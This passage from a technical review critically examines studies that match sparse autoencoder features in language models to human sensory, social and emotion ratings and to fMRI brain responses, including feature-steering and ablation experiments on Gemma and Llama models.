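Consider two invented cases in which a feature correlates with a sensory scale at 0.70 and the scale correlates with concreteness at 0.85. If the feature correlates with concreteness at 0.75, its partial correlation with the scale, controlling for concreteness, is $0.0625/0.348$, or about 0.18, so most of the 0.70 came from concreteness. If the feature correlates with concreteness at only 0.40, the partial correlation is 0.75, and there would be good reason to call the feature sensory. Chlapanis and colleagues report no partial correlations for their features.

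A low partial correlation shows that the ratings can't distinguish a sensory feature from a concreteness feature. The feature may still be related to the senses, because concreteness ratings partly reflect sensory experience, and controlling for concreteness removes some of what "sensory" means.

*The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that concreteness contributes to the resemblance between people and models. The researchers showed 40 German speakers sets of three nouns and asked which was the odd one out. The 9,880 sets covered every combination of three from 40 nouns, so the choices gave a similarity for each pair of words. The researchers then computed similarities for the same pairs from the word vectors of five models and correlated them with the human similarities. The correlations ranged from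 0.14 for GPT-2 to 0.53 for word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

They then fitted a regression that predicts each word vector from the word's concreteness, subtracted the prediction and repeated the comparison. Agreement with people fell by 20.6 per cent on average, and by 26 per cent for word2vec. Removing word frequency, word length or spelling similarity lowered it by less than 7.6 per cent in every case. Removing emotional arousal or valence also had less effect than removing concreteness.

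Iaia and colleagues conclude that concreteness critically drives the alignment. It was the largest of the influences they tested, but about four fifths of the agreement remained without it. They also drew the nouns from the group in which concreteness varied most, which made it more likely to matter. Because they used input embeddings, the result may not carry over to the middle layers of Gemma 3, but it is still reason enough to control for concreteness.

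Word frequency also needs to be controlled for. Troche's nouns range from 0.02 to 2,759 occurrences per million words, and common words appear far more often than rare ones in models' training data. In Iaia and colleagues' study, the vectors of every model except GPT-2 were partly organised by frequency even after controlling for concreteness, whereas the human similarity judgements were not. Frequency could therefore produce a correlation between a feature and a rating scale if common words also score high on that scale, as *day* and *year* might for time. If a feature correlated at 0.37 with time and 0.50 with log frequency, and time correlated with log frequency at 0.40, the partial correlation between the feature and time would be only 0.21. To control for several variables at once, researchers can use regression to predict both the activations and the ratings from those variables, then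 correlate the residuals.

### Noise in the human ratings

Disagreement among raters limits every correlation with their average. The intraclass correlation (ICC) expresses how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between words. If words differ with variance $\sigma_w^2$, and one person's ratings scatter around a word's true value with variance $\sigma_e^2$, the average of $k$ people has an ICC of

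$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_e^2/k}$$

With variances of 1 and 4, a single rater has an ICC of 0.20 and the average of twenty raters has an ICC of 0.83. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same 0.83 from the single rater's 0.20 alone.

Chlapanis and colleagues used these two tools to estimate ceilings for Troche's dimensions, from 0.75 for space to 0.96 for visual form. Troche and colleagues' own ICCs differ somewhat, with 0.84 for space, 0.94 for visual form and a low of 0.81 for social. A feature with a correlation of 0.5 with space would reach 67 per cent of a ceiling of 0.75 but 60 per cent of a ceiling of 0.84, so percentages of a ceiling deserve some caution.

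The ceiling is the correlation expected from a second human panel, whose average contains noise of its own. Chlapanis and colleagues wrongly describe it as the largest correlation expected from a noiseless model. If the ratings have reliability $R$, a predictor that gave every word's true value would correlate with them at $\sqrt{R}$. For space this is $\sqrt{0.75}$, or 0.87, and for visual form it is 0.98. A feature that correlated with space at 0.60 would reach 80 per cent of the correlation expected from a second panel, but 69 per cent of that expected from a noiseless predictor.

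The lower figure is still the right one for testing whether a feature matches a panel as well as another panel would. But it isn't a maximum, so a feature that exceeds it is not a sign of error.

### A narrower range of words

Correlations also depend on how much the words differ. A feature can separate *tomato* from *assumption* easily and be no help in ordering *assumption*, *theory* and *justice*. If researchers keep only words from part of a scale, so that the standard deviation of the ratings falls to a fraction $u$ of its original value, a correlation of $r$ becomes approximately

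$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

Halving the spread turns 0.70 into 0.44, although the relation between feature and ratings is the same as before.

Chlapanis and colleagues tested this for explicit ratings by keeping only the 378 most abstract of Troche's nouns. The average correlation over all 21 models fell from 0.631 to 0.543. Random halves of the list gave 0.630, so the smaller number of words was not the cause. The human ceiling also fell, from 0.871 to 0.751, so the models' average correlation was 72 per cent of the ceiling in both cases. If raters are equally noisy on all words, the lower ceiling implies that the spread of the ratings shrank to about 72 per cent of its original size. The formula then predicts a correlation of about 0.51, close to the measured 0.543. The correlation therefore probably fell because the ratings of abstract words vary less, above all on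 the sensory scales, and not because the models are worse at judging those words.

The paper reports correlations for the features only over the full range of words. Its main subject is the meaning of abstract concepts, so the features most need testing on the abstract half. The food feature, for example, would probably not activate for most of those 378 nouns.

### What a report should contain

These problems call for more than one number per feature. The invented entry below, for a taste feature, contains about the minimum that a reader needs to judge a match:

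| What to report | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Size of the search | 16,384 features in each of 34 layers, 14 scales, 3 prompts |
| $r$ on the nouns used to choose the feature | 0.66 |
| $r$ on the remaining nouns, with no cluster in both parts | 0.58 (95 per cent interval 0.47 to 0.67) |
| Spearman's correlation on the same nouns | 0.52 |
| Share of nouns for which the feature is active | 27% |
| Highest correlation with any other scale | 0.49, touch |
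| $r$ after controlling for concreteness and log frequency | 0.31 |
| $r$ on the most abstract half of the nouns | 0.12 |
| Expected $r$ for a second human panel, and for a noise-free predictor | 0.90 and 0.95 |
| Model's explicit rating, with its wording chosen on the same nouns as the feature | 0.41 |

Only the last row would require running the model again. Chlapanis and colleagues could fill in the other rows from the activations they recorded for the original test and from published word norms.

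## Predicting word ratings and brain responses from many features

A model might spread a broad quality such as socialness over dozens of narrow features, in which case the match between ratings and even the best single feature would understate how much information the model holds about that quality. Researchers test for this by fitting a regression on many features and predicting the ratings of held-out words. Accurate predictions show that the features together hold information about the rating scale, but not that any single feature represents it.

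### Combining features

Ridge regression gives each feature $i$ a weight $\beta_i$ and chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_w \Big(h_w - b - \sum_i \beta_i f_i(w)\Big)^2 + \alpha \sum_i \beta_i^2$$

where $h_w$ is the human rating of word $w$, $f_i(w)$ is the feature's activation for that word and $b$ is a constant. The second term keeps the weights small, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. LASSO regression penalises $|\beta_i|$ instead of $\beta_i^2$. This sets many weights to exactly zero, so it also selects features.

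The invented kinship feature from the eight-noun example correlated with social ratings at 0.60, although it was inactive for *friendship* and *committee*. A second feature that was equally active for those two nouns and inactive for the rest would correlate with the ratings at 0.48 on its own. A regression fitted to both features without a penalty predicts 6.5 for *mother* and *cousin*, 6 for *friendship* and *committee*, and 1.75 for the other four nouns, and these predictions correlate with the ratings at 0.94. The regression can therefore predict social ratings well from two narrow features, even though neither represents social meaning in general.

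A regression with thousands of features can easily overfit. The smaller SAEs for Gemma 2 9B have 16,384 features, more than the 13,915 words in the best-known English emotion norms, so a regression without a penalty could fit almost any set of ratings, including shuffled ones. Researchers guard against this with cross-validation. In the five-fold version, they split the words into five parts, fit the weights on four, predict the fifth, and repeat until every word has a prediction. Like choosing a feature on half the nouns, this keeps selection from inflating the score, but near-synonyms on both sides of a split can still raise it.

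### Emotion words in Gemma 2 and Llama 3

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding and controlling emotion in LLMs through human-aligned representational geometry*, applied this approach to the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They started with 26 emotion categories, such as admiration and surprise, and word associations from a project in which people give three responses to a cue word. For each emotion, they collected the responses people gave to its name and the cues that people answered with its name. This gave them about 290 words per emotion in English and 241 in Chinese.

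They recorded the SAE features for every word and, for each emotion, kept the ten words whose activations were most similar to those of the emotion's name. Each emotion's set contains every feature active for at least one of its ten words. They call the union of the 26 sets the emotion space, and they built one for each language. The counts below are for Gemma's 16,384-feature SAEs. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

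| Layer | English space | Chinese space | In both | Expected in both if the spaces were unrelated | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8,249 | 7,947 | 5,662 | 4,001 | 5,850 |
| 20 | 4,595 | 3,789 | 2,899 | 1,063 | 10,899 |
| 31 | 2,437 | 1,252 | 754 | 186 | 13,449 |

At layer 9, then, half of the dictionary belongs to the English emotion space. Calling one of these an "emotion feature" means only that it was active for at least one of at most 260 words. The procedure doesn't compare these words with unemotional ones, so a feature that responds to nouns, or to any short English word, is included as easily as one for grief. The sets for single emotions are also large, averaging 1,277 features at this layer. Each set came from ten words, so a word must have activated at least 128 features on average. It would be useful to build a second space in the same way from 26 unemotional categories,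 such as furniture and weather, and count the features it shares with the first.

Wu and colleagues also used the features to predict human ratings of valence and arousal for 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. Instead of ridge regression, they used LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. They compared predictions from all features, from the features shared by both emotion spaces, and from the features in neither space. The shared features predicted ratings significantly better than the features in neither space, and did not differ significantly from all features. Predictions were better for valence than for arousal, and worse when the researchers trained LightGBM on one language and tested it on the other.

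The accuracy of the predictions is harder to judge because Wu and colleagues show the correlations as bars in a chart without stating the values. Their significance test doesn't help, because even a very weak prediction would pass it. With this many words, shuffled ratings almost never gave a correlation above 0.01.

The shared features may also have an advantage because they are active for more of the rated words. By construction, the outside features were inactive for every word used to build the two spaces. Many of them probably respond to things like computer code or legal phrases and are inactive for nearly all single words, so they can't help predict anything about those words. The comparison may therefore be between active and inactive features as much as between emotional and unemotional ones. A fairer control would match the two sets on how often their features are active for the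 rated words.

At layer 31, the shared set has only 754 features, under 5 per cent of the dictionary, but is four times as large as expected by chance. Wu and colleagues report that their ranking of the three sets held across layers, SAE widths and both model families. If these 754 features do predict emotion ratings as well as all 16,384, the information is fairly concentrated, though still far from one feature per dimension.

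Two choices probably lowered the scores. First, the models received each word on its own, which Chlapanis and colleagues avoided because it leaves many SAE features inactive. Second, for Llama, Wu and colleagues cite Llama Scope, whose SAEs He and colleagues trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 rather than an instruction-tuned one.

### Dense directions for emotion

None of the three sets is a dense baseline, so the study does not show whether the SAE was needed. Other work suggests that much of the same information is available directly from the residual stream. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) derives one direction for valence and one for arousal from vectors for a set of emotions, then projects words onto them. Over 44,728 English words, the projections correlated with human valence ratings at 0.71 and with arousal ratings at 0.23. Steering along the two directions also worked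 in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, according to the conference abstract.

Arousal was again harder to predict than valence. The paper attributes this to arousal depending on the situation, which an isolated word doesn't supply. Results from emotion vectors taken from whole stories are consistent with this explanation. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) cites correlations of 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and finds that the main direction among emotion vectors also follows human valence in two smaller open models. It also finds that the valence direction depends on which model wrote the stories, so a dense direction, like an SAE feature, isn't a fixed property of a model.

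*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) studied Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the latter of which Wu and colleagues also used. The emotions form a V when laid out in two dimensions, with neutral ones at the point and pleasant and unpleasant ones on separate arms. People's ratings have roughly the same shape, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant words both tend to be exciting.

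### Dense probes for other word properties

The broadest dense study is by Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*. They fitted ridge regressions for 58 word properties, including sensory and motor strength, valence, socialness, frequency and reading speed, at every layer of ten models. Each fit used a random 4,000 of 9,966 words. They then refitted everything with shuffled values and report the difference, which they call selectivity:

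$$R^2_{\text{sel}} = R^2_{\text{obs}} - R^2_{\text{rand}}$$

On held-out words, $R^2$ is negative when the predictions are worse than always guessing the mean. The shuffled fits ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. If the real fit has an $R^2$ of 0.40 and the shuffled fit has −0.20, selectivity is 0.60, although the probe explains only 40 per cent of the variation. Selectivity is therefore good for comparing layers, but it is not a share of variance.

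Tikhomirova and Wulff recorded each word in three ways: alone, in a fixed question about its meaning, and averaged over 50 natural sentences. Both kinds of context gave higher selectivity than the isolated word for every property, by a median of 0.112, and the 50 sentences worked best. This suggests that Wu and colleagues' features would predict better if they were recorded in sentences. It also supports Chlapanis and colleagues' decision to put the nouns in prompts, though they used only three.

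The final layer was not the best for any combination of model and property. In models that generate text, fewer than 1 per cent of the best layers fell in the last fifth of the network. Frequency and similar properties were easiest to predict from early layers, and emotional, sensory and social ones from later layers. Because the last layers were so rarely the best, the jump in candidate features at the last layer of Gemma 3 4B seems even less likely to reflect meaning.

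Dense directions don't need any fitting to ratings, either. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, worked with instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, including the 12B version that Chlapanis and colleagues searched for features. For each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel, they took ten pairs of antonyms and averaged the differences between their embeddings, the vectors with which the model represents tokens before the first layer:

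$$d = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \frac{e_j^{+} - e_j^{-}}{\lVert e_j^{+} - e_j^{-} \rVert}$$

A word's score is the cosine similarity between its embedding and $d$. Over 301 words, these scores correlated with the ratings of a panel of Americans at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. The best single features that Chlapanis and colleagues found reached 0.6 to 0.8 on most dimensions, but they were selected through a large search using the ratings themselves, whereas each direction $d$ was set in advance from antonyms. The words and scales also differ, so the two ranges aren't directly comparable. Still, a fair part of the match with human ratings seems to be available in the embeddings, before the model does any processing.

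Much older methods also find sensory information. Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, predicted the eleven Lancaster scales for 34,110 words and phrases, holding out 15 per cent for testing. With the scales rescaled to run from 0 to 1, guessing the average gave a mean squared error of 0.028. A small neural network using vectors from either word2vec or BERT, an early transformer, cut this by about 43 per cent, to 0.016, even though word2vec learns only from which words occur near each other.

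Gupta and colleagues add that text captures taste and smell especially well, because those scales had the lowest errors. The low errors don't show this, because few words refer to things with a taste or smell. The ratings therefore vary little, and even a poor predictor makes small errors. The right comparison would be the share of variance explained on each scale.

### What an SAE can add

An SAE adds no information to the residual stream, so it can only make the existing information easier to use. For example, arousal in the V-shaped layout rises towards both ends of the valence direction, so no weight on that direction alone can predict it. But if one feature is active for pleasant words and another for unpleasant words, adding the two gives a rough arousal score. A dense probe could do the same with a nonlinear model, or with a separate arousal direction if one exists.

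The better argument for an SAE is that a person can look up what the chosen features respond to, whereas a dense probe returns several thousand weights on numbers that mean little by themselves. This benefit requires that the regression use few features, that it choose roughly the same ones when refitted, and that their descriptions be right. An ensemble of decision trees using hundreds or thousands of features doesn't provide this benefit. Wu and colleagues' predictions are evidence that the information is present, but they explain it hardly better than a dense probe would.

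### Brain responses to 200 sentences

Brain recordings measure human responses to language without relying on ratings, so researchers don't have to choose scales such as "social" in advance or decide how to word them. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) used functional MRI data from eight people who each listened to 200 sentences three times. The scanner measures blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small patches of brain called voxels. They tested whether a model's features for a sentence predict how strongly a given voxel responds to it.

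Lepori and colleagues used the base version of Gemma 2 2B, so their results are not direct evidence about instruction-tuned models. They ran each sentence through the model and averaged the layer 12 SAE features over the sentence's tokens. They also included surprisal, the average negative log-probability of the tokens, which measures how hard a sentence is to predict. For each voxel, they kept the 8,000 features with the strongest individual relation to its response, used LASSO to select a small set of these, and fitted a ridge regression on that set plus surprisal. They did all of this within five-fold cross-validation and scaled the correlations by each voxel's reliability.

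Earlier work on the same recordings had found two main patterns, one for how hard a sentence is to process and one for whether its meaning is abstract or concrete. Lepori and colleagues picked 20 voxels per person at each end of each pattern. Surprisal alone predicted responses in the voxels that respond to difficult sentences as well as surprisal plus features did, but adding the features greatly improved predictions for the abstract and concrete voxels.

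A Matryoshka SAE, the type with the most general features first, predicted about as well as the dense vector, using an average of only 18 features per voxel. An ordinary JumpReLU SAE did somewhat worse. However, LASSO also cut the dense vector's 2,304 numbers down to a set about as small as the Matryoshka one, so the comparison isn't quite with the full vector. A ridge regression on all 2,304 numbers might have done better.

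The selected features are where the SAE earns its place. In 156 of the 160 abstract voxels, the regression gave a negative weight to a feature for descriptions of places and scenes. In 144 it gave a positive weight to one for informal talk about emotions and relationships. This fits the older reading of these voxels and adds detail to it, since "abstract" sentences here are partly emotional ones. (Concreteness may also explain part of the scenery feature's role, just as it confounds single-feature correlations.)

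The selected features were fairly stable for the group but much less so for single voxels. When Lepori and colleagues split the sentences into halves and repeated the analysis, 11 of the 15 most often selected features were the same in both. For an individual abstract voxel, only about 24 per cent of the features selected in either half were selected in both, and for a concrete voxel about 19 per cent. Claims about what the abstract voxels have in common are therefore safer than claims about any one voxel.

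Two of the frequently selected features have no meaning in the usual sense and are active only on the first token. Averaging over a sentence of $T$ tokens turns an activation $a$ into $a/T$, which is larger when the sentence has fewer tokens. Because all the sentences had the same number of words and rare words split into more tokens, this average indirectly measures word frequency. A dense probe could have used the same information without anyone noticing.

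The regressions also relied heavily on general features. The first 128 of roughly 32,000 features in the Matryoshka SAE predicted responses in the brain's language regions better than all the others combined. The five features that readers can inspect in Gemma 3 4B were also among the low-numbered features of a Matryoshka SAE. Lepori and colleagues take this as a sign that brains and language models share their most general distinctions, but they also mention the simpler possibility that fine distinctions cancel out before the scanner can register them, because a voxel pools hundreds of thousands of neurons.

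### A group of voxels tuned to people

Some voxels responded reliably to the sentences but followed neither main pattern. Lepori and colleagues call these "Ghost" voxels and examined 20 per person. On average, no set of features predicted them well, and the best normalised scores were around 0.1. But 32 of the 160 voxels formed a cluster in which the features selected for one voxel also predicted the others, with the same signs. The common features were for people taking part in events, for emotions and relationships, and for possessive pronouns such as *his* and *their*.

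The researchers then kept the cluster's ten features fixed and looked for the same profile in 1,490 further Ghost voxels from anywhere in the left hemisphere. The features predicted 275 of them well. In five of the eight people, enough of these voxels also matched the signs of the original profile to be worth locating. Of the 178 matching voxels in these five people, 143 (80 per cent) were in the left temporoparietal junction, a region known to be involved in reasoning about other people's thoughts. Of the 86 well-predicted voxels with other signs, 20 were in that region.

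Among the studies here, this result comes closest to a feature profile for social meaning that is supported by something other than ratings. The location is persuasive because the search didn't use it. But the evidence is weaker than the counts make it look, because neighbouring voxels carry overlapping signals and the additional voxels came from the same people listening to the same sentences. Three people showed no clear sign of the profile. Lepori and colleagues also had no separate scan to locate the regions each person uses to reason about minds, so they relied on a map averaged over other people. The natural next step would be to repeat the test with new sentences.

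### Kinds of meaning and regions of the brain

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, instead started with kinds of meaning fixed in advance. They analysed GPT-2 XL, an older model with no chat training, and "Llama-3.1-8B", Meta's name for the base version. So neither brain study tested an instruction-tuned model.

Guo and colleagues trained their own SAEs and had GPT-4 sort the features into semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction-related and other. Two human annotators checked a sample. The brain data came from eight people who listened to about six hours of stories. At the layer where GPT-2 XL predicted the brain best, the results were as follows:

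| Predictors | Average correlation with brain responses |
|---|---|
| Raw residual stream | 0.310 |
| All SAE features | 0.304 |
| Semantic features only | 0.285 |
| Random features with the same total variance as the semantic ones | 0.213 |
| All features except the semantic ones | 0.189 |

As in the other study, the SAE predicts almost as well as the dense vector. Semantic features account for most of its predictive power, but without them the remaining features still reach 62 per cent of the full correlation, so the categories overlap considerably. Guo and colleagues report that the SAEs for Llama explain at least 94 per cent of the variance. This is surprisingly high, as those He and colleagues trained on the same model's middle layer explain about 70 per cent, and Guo and colleagues give no reason for the difference.

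For their main test, they divided the semantic features into five kinds: concrete things, events, emotion, social and mental content, and places. From three lines of earlier brain research they predicted which of five regions each kind should match, marking 10 of the 25 combinations. Seven combinations were significant in the data, and six of those were among the ten. If the seven had fallen at random, six or more would have landed there with a probability of

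$$\frac{\binom{10}{6}\binom{15}{1} + \binom{10}{7}}{\binom{25}{7}} \approx 0.007$$

The arithmetic is right, but the text of the paper lists eight significant combinations, all of them predicted, which doesn't match the figures of seven and six. The three lines of research are also less independent than Guo and colleagues say, because Alexander Huth is an author of two of them and of the dataset that supplied the recordings. The correlations for the listed combinations all lie between 0.119 and 0.141, so the regions differ by degree and none is exclusive to one kind of meaning.

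Guo and colleagues also report that semantic features improve predictions of how long people take to read each word, with $p < 0.001$ in two datasets. This looks doubtful because they compressed the features to 50 numbers per word, and adding 50 predictors improves a model's fit even when they are irrelevant. The reported improvements in log-likelihood are 38.4 for self-paced reading and, in an eye-tracking dataset, 24.7 for the first pass over a word and 31.2 for total reading time. Doubling these gives likelihood-ratio statistics of 76.8, 49.4 and 62.4, for which the $p$-values with 50 degrees of freedom would be about 0.009, 0.50 and 0.11.

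Guo and colleagues also compared the SAE's semantic features with four published ratings per word (concreteness, valence, arousal and socialness). The ratings predicted brain responses at 0.194, against 0.285 for the features, and only two of the 25 combinations of meaning and region were significant. They conclude that the SAE captures meaning in context, which fixed ratings miss. That is probably right, but they used about 6,700 features and only four ratings, and the ratings still reached 68 per cent of the features' score. A fairer test would use equal numbers of predictors, for instance by choosing four features on some of the stories and comparing them with the four ratings on the rest.

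## Changing a feature and measuring what the model writes

A feature could closely follow human social ratings without affecting what the model writes. To test for an effect, researchers change the feature while the model runs, which is called steering, and compare the output with what the model writes without the change.

### Clamping a feature and adding its direction

Clamping sets a feature's activation to a chosen value $c$. If everything else in the vector stays the same, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, the new vector is

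$$x' = x + \big(c - f_i(x)\big)\,d_i$$

Additive steering ignores the current activation and adds a fixed amount $\alpha$ of the feature's direction:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,d_i$$

In the earlier toy example, $x$ was $(1.3, 1.6)$, and the third unit had the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and an activation of 2.06. Clamping that unit at 4 changes $x$ to $(2.464, 3.152)$, while adding four times its direction to $x$ gives $(3.7, 4.8)$. Clamping the unit at zero, which is called ablation, leaves $(0.064, -0.048)$.

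If raising a feature makes the model write more social words, the feature's direction can cause that change, which a correlation can't show. Ablation removes the feature's existing activity to test whether the output depended on it, so it changes nothing at positions where the feature was inactive. Both methods of raising a feature test the encoder very little, because additive steering doesn't use it and clamping at a high value gives nearly the same result whatever the activation was before. An increase in social words therefore doesn't confirm that the feature's ordinary activations measure social meaning.

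Steering strengths are hard to compare between models. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and de Oliveira (2026) used strengths of 8 to 14 for twelve emotion features in Llama 3.1 8B, but 200 to 1,200 in Gemma 2 9B. Their formula divides each direction by its length, so the strength is the length of the added vector in both models. The difference therefore can't come from how the two SAEs scale their directions, which is the paper's main explanation. A likelier reason is that Gemma's residual-stream vectors are much longer.

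A feature may also seem to have no effect because the steering was too weak. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 2.7 per cent of features at layer 20 of a 9B model and 46 per cent at layer 36 had no measurable effect at any strength tested.

### Steering Gemma 3 4B

Chlapanis and colleagues repeated the Harpaintner listing task on Gemma 3 4B while clamping one feature for each kind of grounding dimension. They set each feature's activation to twice its median for the noun that activated it most in their candidate search. For the internal-state feature they used the median, because at twice the median the model no longer followed the instructions properly.

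| Clamped feature | Category counted as the target | Change in the category's share |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory | Sensorimotor | +5.3 |
| Motor | Sensorimotor | +4.7 |
| Internal state | Internal state | +9.4 |
| Social | Social | +14.7 |
| Magnitude | Verbal association | +1.7 |

The paper gives these changes as percentages, which probably means percentage points. If so, the social feature has a large effect, because the share of social properties, whatever it was before, is at least 14.7 per cent afterwards. That is almost twice the share in the properties people write, which is 7.8 per cent.

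The motor and magnitude results are much weaker evidence. Motor and sensory properties belong to the same category, so the motor feature could be adding colours and sounds. Magnitude has no category of its own, and the target chosen for it was verbal association, which models already overuse. The change of 1.7 points is also small. With one run of 293 nouns and four properties each, chance alone would typically shift the verbal share by about 1.5 points, or by 0.65 points if both versions of the model had ten runs.

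It isn't entirely clear which features the researchers clamped. The main text says they used the feature with the highest correlation for each dimension, but the appendix seems to describe the clamped sensory and internal features as those listed on Neuronpedia, which don't have the highest correlations. This matters most for the social result, because the listed social feature responds to kinship. If they clamped that one, many of the extra social properties may refer to relatives, such as mothers and cousins.

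Chlapanis and colleagues report comparing the steered model only with the unsteered one and mention no random or matched control features. A control is important because the four categories' shares always add up to 100 per cent, so any disturbance that reduces one category must increase another. A good control would clamp a feature from the same layer that is about as active as the target feature but unrelated to the ratings, and would move the vector equally far. It would also help to clamp each category's feature and count properties in the other categories, for example by clamping the social feature and counting internal-state properties. For the sensory and internal features, the paper does report that the other categories fell or stayed almost constant.

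The introduction says that steering validates the features, but the later analysis calls it "merely" a "methodological sanity check". The reason given is that artificial amplification overrides the model's natural structure and does not close the gap with people. There is also a mathematical reason why clamping would not be expected to close it. If clamping adds the same amount to a category's share for every word, that category's correlation with the human shares stays exactly where it was. An invented example for internal-state properties compares this with multiplying the feature's activation, which pushes hardest on the words where the feature is already active:

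| Noun | People | Unsteered model | Equal push | Push in proportion to activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nightmare | 60% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| jealousy | 40% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
| fitness | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| theory | 10% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Correlation with people | | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The equal push raises the model's average share to 30 per cent, close to the human average of 32.5, but leaves the match between words as poor as before. Real clamping would not affect every word equally, so the correlation could rise or fall somewhat. Chlapanis and colleagues report no mean r for the steered model. The task is worth running again with the activations multiplied, to show whether the feature's own differences between words can make the lists more like human ones.

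### Steering sentences towards an emotion

The study of emotion spaces in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B also included steering. An earlier version of it, by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, describes the procedure in detail. The set for *fear* in Gemma has 986 features, too many to add at once. To reduce it, the researchers arranged the activations for up to ten fear words in a matrix $S$, with one row per word and one column per feature, and applied non-negative matrix factorisation:

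$$S \approx W H$$

Neither $W$ nor $H$ contains negative numbers. Each row of $H$ describes a group of features that tend to be active together, and $W$ gives the strength of each group for each word. Wu and colleagues kept the most prominent features of the top-ranked groups, which left 45 for fear. They then added the sum of the 45 directions, multiplied by a steering factor $\alpha$, at every position $t$ of the prompt:

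$$x'_t = x_t + \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{45} d_{i_j}$$

For each of 400 words with near-average valence, both models had to write one realistic sentence containing the word. The steering factor was 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model then scored each sentence for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutrality. Without steering, RoBERTa classed most sentences as neutral. As the factor rose, the average score for the target emotion rose steadily in both models, while the scores for the other emotions and for neutrality generally fell.

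The same factor can add vectors of different lengths for different emotions, because the length depends on the number of features. If 45 directions of length 1 are nearly perpendicular, their sum has a length of about $\sqrt{45}$, or 6.7, so a factor of 20 adds a vector of length 134. With 32 features the length would be 113. Both lengths would be greater if the directions were partly aligned. The average was 40 features per emotion in Gemma but fewer than four in Llama. Wu and colleagues say they optimised these numbers for each emotion, but their description of the method doesn't give the criterion. If the criterion was success at steering, the results partly reflect that choice.

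They don't describe using a random vector as a control. Their significance test shuffles the steering factors among the sentences, which shows that steering strength matters but not that these particular directions do. The six emotions partly compensate by serving as controls for one another. A general disturbance to the model might make sentences sound more fearful, but it would be unlikely to make them joyful with one vector and disgusted with another.

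The classifier is a more serious limit. A sentence can score high for fear because it contains *terrified*, whether or not it makes sense, and no human readers judged the sentences. The longer answers that Wu and colleagues print as examples are fluent, though not always on target. Gemma calls a moving painting "an insult" when steered towards anger, but when steered towards amusement, it presents a customer who has just missed the last item in a shop as disappointed and hoping for a restock rather than amused. The researchers acknowledge that subtle emotions remain difficult, especially at high steering strengths.

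### Removing features from an emotion judgement

Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, used ablation to find which features a model relies on to recognise an emotion. Their seven models include the instruction-tuned 4B and 12B versions of Gemma 3. They gave each model 9,870 descriptions of experiences, which people had labelled with their own emotions, and ended each prompt with "the emotion implied is:". They then compared the scores (logits) that the model gave to six emotion words.

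For each emotion, they ablated the most active features one at a time and recorded how much the scores changed. Let $p_e$ be a feature's effect on emotion $e$ as a share of its total effect on all six. The normalised entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 6}\sum_{e} p_e \log p_e$$

The entropy of a feature's effects is 0 if the feature affects only one emotion and 1 if it affects all six equally. Shu and colleagues selected the low-entropy features, then kept the smallest set of these whose joint removal had nearly the full effect. This left an average of 3.3 features per layer for each emotion.

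Ablating these few features in the final layers of Gemma 2 9B changed up to about 80 per cent of previously correct answers. Ablating such features in the earliest layers where they occur changed less than 20 per cent. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models generally changed fewer answers, especially for sadness and fear, so their judgements seem to depend less on any one small set of features.

Shu and colleagues chose the features because ablating them changed the scores of emotion words, so the high figure for the features' joint effect partly reflects that choice. A feature in one of the last layers may also do little more than promote the word *fear* after earlier layers have determined that answer. To get some idea of how the effect passes between layers, the researchers ablated an emotion's features in one layer, then reset its features in the next selected layer to their normal values.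 This recovered 73 to 105 per cent of the lost score for fear and 51 to 75 per cent for disgust.

They also copied activations from one text into another. Copying the activations of fear features often changed the model's answer to fear, but copying those of disgust features often changed it to anger. A feature can therefore be active on text about disgusting experiences and still lead the model to answer with a neighbouring emotion.

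Finally, Shu and colleagues learned one multiplier for each selected feature, an average of 251 per model, to improve recognition. Unlike clamping, this keeps the differences in activation between texts. They compared it with adding dense emotion vectors that use no SAE. Macro-F1 is an accuracy measure averaged over the six emotions, and perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text:

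| Method | Gemma 3 4B, macro-F1 | Perplexity | Gemma 3 12B, macro-F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.58 | 34.26 | 0.61 | 18.38 |
| Dense emotion vectors | 0.65 | 61.48 | 0.67 | 21.86 |
| Rescaled SAE features | 0.68 | 32.90 | 0.70 | 18.31 |

The rescaled features do slightly better than the dense vectors and avoid the damage those vectors cause in the 4B model. This is stronger evidence for SAEs than the regressions on word ratings, where a dense probe did about as well. But when Shu and colleagues simply amplified all the features for surprise, recognition got worse for nearly all emotions, because those features are also weakly active on texts about other feelings.

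### Emotion words and emotional tone

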